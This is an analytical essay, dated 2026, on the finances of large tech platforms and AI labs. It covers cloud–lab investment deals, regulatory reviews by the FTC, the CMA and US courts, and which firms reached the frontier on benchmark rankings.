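By 2026 the largest platforms' profits no longer covered their capital spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), an investor's running tally, puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year.

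Operating cash flow is the cash a company's businesses bring in after paying their running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure, and a company with negative free cash flow has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. The Alphabet figures below come from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), and the Amazon figures from 董's *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*. Meta's come from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), except its operating cash flow, which is calculated from its free cash flow and capital expenditure. Microsoft's come from *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社.

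| July–September 2026, in billions | Capital expenditure | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 | $42.4 | −$33.5 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 | $42.3 | −$9.1 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 | Enough to cover cash purchases | Positive |
| Meta | $34.9 | $32.8 | −$2.1 |

The companies count leased equipment differently, so small differences between them mean little.

The cost of AI has outgrown Alphabet's profits from search. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion, about $12 billion less than Alphabet's capital expenditure. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter. It had announced in June that it was raising $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google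 Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's businesses brought in $127.1 billion, enough to cover 96 percent of its capital expenditure. Gerut quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who wrote that shareholders' money was now paying for Alphabet's AI expansion instead of the company's own cash, but that has been an exaggeration so far. The third quarter also looked worse than usual because Alphabet paid a European fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. However, Alphabet plans to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter, and Gerut reports that its annual capital expenditure could rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027.

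Growth in Google's search advertising revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that people clicked on 8 percent more ads and advertisers paid 4 percent more per click, which together account for nearly all of the third-quarter growth. Some investors fear that chatbots, including Google's own, are taking searches away from the business that has paid for Google's AI work.

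Meta depends on advertising more than Google does. Ads brought in 98 percent of Meta's revenue, and the company came close to covering its spending. Fitzgerald notes that Meta is paying only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of datacenters in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent when they open.

Amazon borrowed the most, with its long-term debt rising from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $173.1 billion nine months later. Amazon sells ads, but its cloud business made $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion operating profit, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

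Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, and it earns comparatively little from advertising. Its search and advertising business is part of a division that also sells Windows licences and Xbox consoles, and the whole division brought in $15.5 billion of Microsoft's $92.3 billion revenue. Large profits therefore helped companies cover their costs in 2026, but it made little difference whether those profits came from advertising.

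Much of this capacity serves cloud customers and the companies' other products, so none of these sums is the cost of building a frontier model. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, so customers are paying for some of the spending. But a lab that needs the same chips and electricity has to compete with companies spending these sums.

### What the labs earn

Anthropic, which has never owned an advertising business, reported revenue of $17 billion for the same three months, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the details from the company's November filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the previous quarter. It attributed the loss to computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more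 than capacity under its long-term contracts, and also cited a $2 billion noncash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity.

The quarter's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic has issued notes that investors can exchange for shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. Anthropic's day-to-day business was close to breaking even.

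Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of similar commitments, but that is only about two years of its revenue. The 13-year figure assumes no growth, and Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in a single quarter. If its revenue tripled and then stayed there, the commitments would equal a little over four years of revenue. The commitments also exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, which the filing lists separately, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

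OpenAI has relied more heavily on investors. In March 2026 it completed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, and said its revenue was about $2 billion a month. The round equaled more than four-fifths of Google's search advertising revenue in 2021, though investors had promised to provide part of the money later.

OpenAI has also started selling ads, which Altman had called a last resort in 2024. It began testing them in ChatGPT with some American users in February 2026, and six weeks later they were bringing in revenue at a rate of over $100 million a year. Google Search earned $100 million about every three and a half hours in the third quarter. ChatGPT has the audience to support a much bigger advertising business, but until OpenAI builds one, it will depend on subscriptions, business customers and investors.

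Advertising profits were most important before about 2019, when frontier research had few customers and Google could fund it with a small share of its profits. Investors took over much of the funding once labs had products to show them, and by 2026 customers were paying most of Anthropic's running costs. Labs still need investors to fund expansion.

### If investors lost confidence

Investors were already nervous in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the day after it reported results, erasing about $500 billion of market value in the company's worst trading day ever (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

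If its share price fell, Alphabet would still earn money from search because people would keep using it. To fund capital expenditure from third-quarter operating cash flow alone, Alphabet would have had to cut that spending by 18 percent, Meta by 6 percent and Amazon by 44 percent, while Microsoft would not have needed to cut at all. The quarterly figure overstates Amazon's shortfall, because its operating cash flow covered four-fifths of its capital expenditure over the previous twelve months.

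In practice the platforms could not cut back this quickly, because they too have signed contracts that run for years. They would also lose some income, since AI labs are among their biggest cloud customers. But they would still own the datacenters and could use the spare machines themselves.

Anthropic could survive a bad year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of its commitments, about half that amount, fall due within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate, and Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other costs. It would have trouble later, when the rest of its commitments fell due.

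Anthropic hoped to raise about $100 billion by going public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to media reports cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). If investors had refused, Anthropic could have kept its existing models running, but it would have had to slow its expansion or renegotiate contracts while Google kept building with money from search. OpenAI would face the same choice with less certainty, because it has relied more on new investment.

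A new lab with no customers would suffer most. Its position would be much like DeepMind's in 2013, and its best option might also be to sell itself to a company with profits to spare.

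## Deals between AI labs and cloud companies

DeepMind got steady funding by selling itself to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed independent and signed contracts with cloud companies, which rent out computing power from their datacenters. These contracts gave them much of what a parent company would have provided.

In a typical deal, the cloud company buys shares in the lab, and the lab promises to buy computing from the cloud company for years. The lab may also give the cloud company a share of its revenue, early or exclusive access to its models, or the right to resell them. In return, the lab gets cash, discounted computing and a better chance of obtaining scarce chips.

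A cloud company can buy shares in an AI lab more cheaply than an ordinary investor can if the lab spends the money on its cloud. Suppose the company pays $10 billion for shares, the lab spends it all on the company's cloud, and the computing costs $6 billion to provide. The shares then cost the company a net $6 billion, while anyone else would pay $10 billion. The company saves this money only if it has spare capacity. When chips are scarce, it could have sold each hour of computing the lab uses to another customer at full price.

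### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI agreed to use no other cloud provider. Microsoft then built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone, and the two companies renewed the exclusive arrangement in January 2023. By October 2024 Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, according to the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models and was entitled to a share of its profits, reportedly up to $92 billion.

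Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their deal in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. Microsoft received a 27 percent stake in the new company, worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to OpenAI, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing orders before other suppliers could.

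The new terms also changed what would happen if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Under the old terms, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI and so limit Microsoft's rights. The new terms gave that decision to an independent panel and let Microsoft keep its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, even after AGI.

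The remaining exclusive rights soon caused conflict. Amazon promised OpenAI an investment of as much as $50 billion in February 2026, and the lab enlarged its contract with Amazon's cloud, according to the website index.vn. Microsoft reportedly considered suing both companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's head of revenue, wrote in an internal memo that the partnership with Microsoft had limited OpenAI's reach among business customers.

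The two companies settled the matter on 27 April 2026 with the following terms, which Microsoft (2026) published:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. New products still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever its technology achieves by then.

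OpenAI's payments are 20 percent of its revenue, according to index.vn.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic took money from two competing cloud companies, Google and Amazon. Google invested $550 million in early 2023 and promised up to $2 billion more that October. Amazon had committed $8 billion by November 2024. In 2026, Google announced that it would invest up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion of it immediately, according to Fortune (2026).

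Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Most of the figures below come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, and the conditions on further funding come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested, including at the listing | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
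| Share of Anthropic after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value of that share at $83 | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Least that Anthropic must spend on computing | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Main conditions on further money | Delivery of computing capacity | Anthropic's revenue, and terms in some computing contracts |

Google can delay paying Anthropic if Anthropic misses a revenue target. Anthropic had always exceeded the targets, but it would need the money most if it missed one.

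Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. The co-founders control Anthropic through a company that holds one special share, and that company had 50.1 percent of the votes in a preliminary filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon also holds loans that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all into shares. A cap in the agreement prevents full conversion, but Amazon can waive it.

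Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, and Anthropic has promised to buy at least $44.9 billion of computing from Microsoft. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three cloud companies total $276.2 billion. Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, and it can leave a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

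### What the FTC's staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. The staff used press reports as well as contracts and internal documents that the companies submitted through September 2024. They published their findings in January 2025 and took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

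The staff blacked out many details and often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term, so readers usually can't tell which companies had agreed to it. Some terms gave the cloud company a say in the lab's business. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not offer a new model to its own customers before it was available on its partner's cloud. Another term gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

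Cloud companies also learned a lot about the labs, whose models compete with their own. One cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue, and one planned to train its models on its partner's output. A cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Another document described the arrangement as a "crystal ball" that showed AI's future computing needs, which helps a company decide what chips and datacenters to build.

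The labs got help from engineers and discounts well above some that the cloud companies advertised. The staff did not know what discounts other large customers negotiated in private, so they could not tell how unusual the labs' discounts were.

These documents are good evidence that the partnerships helped the platforms catch up in AI as well as helping the labs get computing power. But they describe the terms of 2024. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) records that two of the five commissioners disagreed with part of the study. Ferguson became the FTC's chair three days after the statement.

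### When an investor can tell a lab what to do

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move there. The board took Altman back within five days.

Microsoft's offer was credible because the company owned the computers and had rights to OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said that week that "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The employees might have won without Microsoft, since a lab can't run without its staff, but they would have had a harder time finding somewhere to continue the same work. Microsoft had power over OpenAI in a crisis, but it had little over the lab's ordinary decisions and had been unable to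 prevent the dismissal.

Exclusive rights gave Microsoft a more regular kind of control, because they limited where OpenAI could buy computing and sell its models. OpenAI escaped most of these limits between 2025 and 2026, when Amazon, Oracle and others wanted its business. In exchange, it promised Microsoft $250 billion in purchases in the October 2025 agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes Microsoft's payments to OpenAI as what OpenAI gave up in the April 2026 settlement.

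Anthropic had more than one supplier from early on. No single supplier can shut it down, and Google's investment did not stop it from selling models that compete directly with Gemini. But having several suppliers frees a lab only if it can move its work between them, and Anthropic can't spend money it already owes these companies on a better offer elsewhere. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the minimum payments to Google at about $16.5 billion a year. Adding the payments to Amazon and Microsoft, spread evenly over the years of each deal, brings the total to about $34 billion a year, half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

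Moving to another cloud company would also be slow, because software tuned for Google's chips needs more work to run as well on Nvidia's, and no other cloud company has that much idle capacity. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might put their own needs first, or those of competitors in which they have invested.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI are easier to leave. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in early 2027. This protects Anthropic if it needs less computing than it expected, but it would also let SpaceXAI, a competitor, withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing in three months.

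Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for customers. Sales through their marketplaces made up about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A cloud company could put pressure on Anthropic by promoting its own models to the same customers, without restricting Anthropic's supply of chips.

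### British merger reviews

British law has a test for this sort of influence. The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, can review a deal as a merger if one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, which doesn't require a majority of the votes. The companies' business in the UK must also be large enough. The CMA applied the test to five AI deals:

| Deal | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
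| Microsoft and Mistral, a French lab | May 2024 | Microsoft's small investment did not give it material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection, an American lab | September 2024 | Counted as a merger, but did not threaten competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Too little UK business to qualify |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later move to control |

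The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for 15 months, and the companies loosened the partnership during the review. The CMA examined whether Microsoft had gone from influencing OpenAI to controlling its commercial policy, which would have counted as a new merger. It decided that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had come to rely on Microsoft less for computing. The CMA added that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

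The CMA's finding fits what happened in 2023, when Microsoft could influence OpenAI but not control it. The Amazon decision depended on the size of Anthropic's UK business, so it did not settle how much influence Amazon had over the company.

### Hiring a team without buying the company

Microsoft's deal with Inflection differs from the others in the table because Microsoft wanted the company's people, not a computing customer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including the co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, without buying the company. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection survived and turned to other work.

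Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, hiring its chief executive and much of its team. In August Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence from the chatbot company Character.AI and hired its founders. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had co-written the transformer paper before leaving Google in 2021. He became one of the leaders of Gemini.

A lab might agree to such a deal because it can't afford the next model. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, a huge sum for a startup of its age but still too little to keep up. Competition law was probably another reason for the unusual form, since buying a whole company normally brings a merger review. Britain's CMA still reviewed the deal, treating Inflection's team and know-how as a business that Microsoft had acquired.

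Microsoft's contract with OpenAI reportedly helped bring about Google's deal with Windsurf, which made a coding tool. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the sale fell through, reportedly in part because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have extended to Windsurf's. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and licensed its technology for a reported $2.4 billion.

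### Google's investments in the search case

The US government also tried to limit Google's AI investments through the search case. In November 2024 the Justice Department and the states suing alongside it proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with its search engine, which would have included Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would harm both Anthropic and competition in AI. In March 2025 the plaintiffs dropped the forced sale and asked only that Google notify them of future AI investments.

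In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to require Google to notify the plaintiffs before making new AI investments, so Google could put billions more into Anthropic in 2026 without telling them first. American merger law generally doesn't require advance notice of such investments either. Companies must report large purchases of voting shares in advance, but generally not purchases of non-voting shares, the kind Google holds.

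### Money that comes back as cloud sales

Critics object that the investments are circular. A cloud company gives a lab money, the lab spends it on that company's computing, and the cloud company reports the spending as sales. Sales growth might then reflect the investor's own money rather than demand for AI.

The FTC's staff used the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in an AI lab and the lab buys that company's services. They found that several of the companies seemed to link their investments to the lab's purchases. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investments and its cloud sales. But another listed a large commitment to buy its cloud services as the first reason for its partnership. A cloud company noted that it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

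The objection was strong when these deals began. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, yet it had reportedly promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. Customers' payments could not cover those commitments at the time, so Anthropic needed investors' money. Google had then invested only $2.55 billion, less than Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend with it.

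By 2026, Amazon and Google had invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, which owed them at least $231 billion for computing, so their investment could cover less than a quarter of the bill. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs were four times as high. Those costs fell from 251 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 percent. Anthropic is using the computing, and its customers now pay enough to cover the cost.

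Some of those customers are also investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own products. Suppliers also still provide financing. Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as IOUs at 9 percent interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

The investors' gains are less certain than their sales. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies between January and September 2026, mostly on its Anthropic shares. At the end of September, Amazon valued its loans to Anthropic at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. If Anthropic lost its customers, Amazon could lose on its shares, its loans and its cloud contract at the same time.

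## Which firms reached the frontier and what they owned

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the best public models in late 2026. Google runs on its own datacenters and chips, while the other two rent most of their computing from larger companies. Judging how much ownership mattered requires comparing these three with firms that had similar assets and did worse, and that requires a rule for which firms count as frontier firms.

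### A test for the frontier

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. One of the coding tests gives a model 132 tasks in real software projects and checks whether the projects' maintainers would accept its changes. In version 5, released in October 2026, 60 percent of the score comes from tests whose questions or answers are private, so developers can't easily train on them.

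In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. When version 5 of the index came out three weeks earlier, no lab besides these three had a model above 50. A score of 55 is therefore a convenient line for the frontier in November 2026, though on these scores any line between 51 and 60 picks out the same three firms.

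The list was different in mid-July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts six labs with models above 50 on an earlier version of the index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Meta and the Chinese lab Z AI. Google was missing, although it had more chips than any of them. Its assets did not keep it at the frontier, though they may have helped it recover within four months.

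Other rankings order the firms differently. On Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, Google's models held the top three places in the week of 16–22 November. ITHome's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. But only 24 points separated first place from seventh, so voters would prefer the first-placed model to the seventh about 53 percent of the time. The votes also measure which answers people like, and casual questions may not reveal which model is more capable.

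The Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text, so it may underrate firms that build for Chinese, Russian or Korean users. But several Chinese labs do well on it, so language alone can't explain a low score.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and a few months behind the best proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) checks when a public proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures are minimums, because labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gave an average lag of about four months. The gap also depends on the tests used. When Artificial Analysis moved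 to version 5, the distance between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

### The firms and their assets

The table covers sixteen firms. "User data" means data from products other than AI chatbots. "Close" describes a firm that missed the line of 55 but had a model in the index's top ten at the end of May 2026 or one scoring above 50 in July.

| Firm | General search engine | User data | Datacenters | Advertising income | At the frontier, November 2026 |
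|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Largest in the world | Search, YouTube, Maps, Android | Own, with own chips | Very large | Yes |
| Microsoft | Bing | Bing, Windows, LinkedIn | Own | Moderate | No |
| Meta | None | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Own | Very large | Close |
| Amazon | None, only product search | Shopping | Own, with own chips | Large | No |
| Apple | None | Phones, App Store | Own and rented | Small, plus payments from Google | No |
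| Baidu | Leader in China | Search, maps | Own | Large | No |
| Yandex | Leader in Russia | Search, maps, taxis | Own | Large in Russia | No |
| Naver | Leader in South Korea | Search, blogs, shopping | Own | Large in South Korea | No |
| ByteDance | Small | TikTok, Douyin | Own and rented | Very large | No |
| Alibaba | Small | Shopping | Own | Large | Close |
| OpenAI | Building an index | None | Mostly rented | Small, since 2026 | Yes |
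| Anthropic | None | None | Mostly rented | None | Yes |
| xAI | None | X, since 2025 | Own | Modest, from X | Close |
| DeepSeek | None | None | Own, small | None | No |
| Moonshot | None | None | Rented | None | Close |
| Mistral | None | None | Mostly rented | None | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without a search engine, an established advertising business or many datacenters of their own, so firms did not need to own these things. Anthropic is the clearer example, because it had no users before it released Claude in 2023 and no search index afterwards. Both companies still relied on rented chips.

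Five of the sixteen firms run a major general search engine, and only Google reached the frontier. Yandex and Naver had the same kinds of assets as Google on a national scale. In 2021 Naver trained HyperCLOVA, a Korean model with 204 billion parameters (more than GPT-3), largely on text from its own blogs, forums and news pages. But both firms later used parts of Alibaba's Qwen models. Yandex said in 2025 that it had started training one of its main models from Qwen's parameters. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped Naver from a contest to build a national AI model, partly because its entry used a component of Qwen. Sanctions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine also cut off Yandex's supply of chips, and many of its engineers left the country.

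One of the five search owners in the table reached the frontier, as did two of the eleven other firms, which is nearly the same rate. The comparison is biased against search owners because the table includes nearly every company with a big search engine but omits the many AI startups that had none and never reached the frontier. Adding a hundred of those startups would lower the rate for firms without a search engine to below 2 percent. A search company probably had better odds than a typical startup, but search companies are also rich, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of the search engine from the effect of the money.

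### Companies that had the assets and fell short

Microsoft is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it was putting most of its money into OpenAI's lab and so did not fully test what its own assets could do. Its researchers were among the best in the world in 2015, when four of them in Beijing designed ResNet, the 152-layer network that won that year's ImageNet contest. All four later left. After the 2019 email about how far Microsoft was behind Google, the company paid OpenAI to build the models it needed, under a contract that restricted Microsoft's own pursuit of artificial general intelligence until October 2025. It did not release a large language model trained entirely in-house until MAI-1-preview in August 2025. Microsoft was not among the six labs above 50 in July 2026, and it still sells other companies' models.

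Meta's position changed a lot while its assets stayed much the same. When Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, it was only 71 days behind the best proprietary models by Raschka's measure. Meta then lost ground. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four Meta models among the key open-weight releases from February 2023 to July 2024 and none in the next two years. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data-labelling company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new lab, and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. About a year later, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index.

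Facebook and Instagram had billions of users throughout, so their data can't explain why Meta fell behind or why it recovered. New researchers and a great deal of new spending are more likely explanations. Meta said it had caught up when it released Muse Wonder in October 2026 (Bell, 2026, *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*). Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model as a frontier model that leads on agents for personal and professional tasks. Two weeks later, a version of it led one of the index's nine tests, on reading long documents, and was close to the leader overall, scoring no higher than 50 against the leader's 58.

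Baidu's record casts some doubt on the idea that search companies have a natural advantage in AI. It has run China's leading search engine since the 2000s, and it took up deep learning early. In 2012 it bid against Google to hire the team behind AlexNet. It opened a deep learning institute the next year and recruited Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain. In 2017 its researchers published one of the first papers showing that a model's errors fall predictably as data and model size grow. In March 2023 it was the first of the big Chinese internet companies to present a rival to ChatGPT. Yet lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) lists no Baidu model in the index's top ten on 31 May 2026, though it lists one each from Alibaba and Moonshot.

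DeepSeek, by contrast, grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. DeepSeek said that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That count is less than a hundredth of the chip-hours roughly estimated for Grok 4, but it excludes earlier experiments. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, was 130 days behind the frontier. The following month Baidu, which had a search engine and its own language models, added R1 to its search results.

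DeepSeek's success was also limited. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the paper is comparing R1 with newer Chinese models that can do many of the coding jobs Anthropic sells. By late October 2026, DeepSeek's highest-scoring model on the Intelligence Index had 32 points, 26 below the leader. DeepSeek showed that a firm with no platform could get within a few months of the frontier on a modest budget, but not that such a firm could stay there.

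Apple had the money to build a frontier model but chose not to spend it that way. In its 2024 financial year it had about $109 billion left after capital expenditure and used about $95 billion to buy back its own shares. It trained the models for its Apple Intelligence features on chips rented from Google, sent harder questions to ChatGPT, and in 2025 delayed a promised overhaul of its Siri assistant. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's models. Apple's case shows that cash, customers and a billion devices were not enough to put a firm at the frontier. It doesn't show whether user data would have been enough, because Apple collects less data than its rivals, partly because it sells privacy as a feature. A company in Apple's position might not mind being behind, since it could buy a good model for much less than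 building one.

Amazon sells Anthropic's models and could have done the same with them, but it kept building its own. It has the largest cloud business, its own chips and a large advertising income, but Ergo still came out 175 days behind.

### Labs that started with little

xAI reached the neighbourhood of the frontier faster than any other lab. Musk founded it in 2023, and the next year it assembled a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in, by its own account, 122 days. In August 2026 its Grok 4.6 model was about level with OpenAI's best on the Intelligence Index and just behind Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Musk predicted that the next version would beat every existing model. By late October Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The social network X may have helped with recent news and with finding users, but xAI got most of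 the way there by raising money and building datacenters quickly.

Moonshot had even less when it began in Beijing in 2023. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked on language models with researchers at Google and Facebook. Kimi K3 entered the Intelligence Index in July 2026 in third place with 57 points, three behind the leader. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led all models on one of the coding tests in October but scored 46 overall. Moonshot did have the backing of a platform company, Alibaba, which had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of it by 2024. The model's weights are public, so Alibaba's investment has also helped its competitors.

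The French lab Mistral began in the same year, with founders from DeepMind and Meta, and soon published some of the best open-weight models. Lambert's timeline includes two of them, both from 2023. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists Mistral Large 4 with a score of 26 in early November 2026, including 41 on office work and only 13 on science. Neither Mistral nor Moonshot owned any of the four assets, so the assets can't explain the gap between them. Money alone doesn't explain it either, because Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a single round in September 2025.

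### Other explanations

Researchers' moves between companies explain some of these differences better than the companies' assets do. Ilya Sutskever worked on AlexNet, joined Google when it hired that team, and left in 2015 to help found OpenAI. Dario Amodei worked at Baidu and then Google before joining OpenAI, which he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic. Two researchers who co-wrote Meta's first LLaMA paper co-founded Mistral, and all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023. DeepSeek is an exception, because its founder came from finance and hired mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities.

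But researchers go where they expect to have enough chips, and Meta recruited many of its new staff in 2025 by offering money and compute that few others could. A good team may therefore be partly a result of a firm's assets. Still, Google's best-known researchers left despite its assets, and Amodei left Baidu.

Focus is a second possible explanation, though people usually notice it in the firms that won. OpenAI put much of its resources into a series of increasingly large language models. Google divided its effort between Google Brain and DeepMind, which had separate projects and leaders until it merged them in 2023. Anthropic has concentrated on language models and sells mainly to businesses. Inflection and Adept were focused too, but both lost their leaders to bigger companies in 2024. Focus probably helps a lab that has chosen its product well, but it doesn't keep a lab from running out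 of money.

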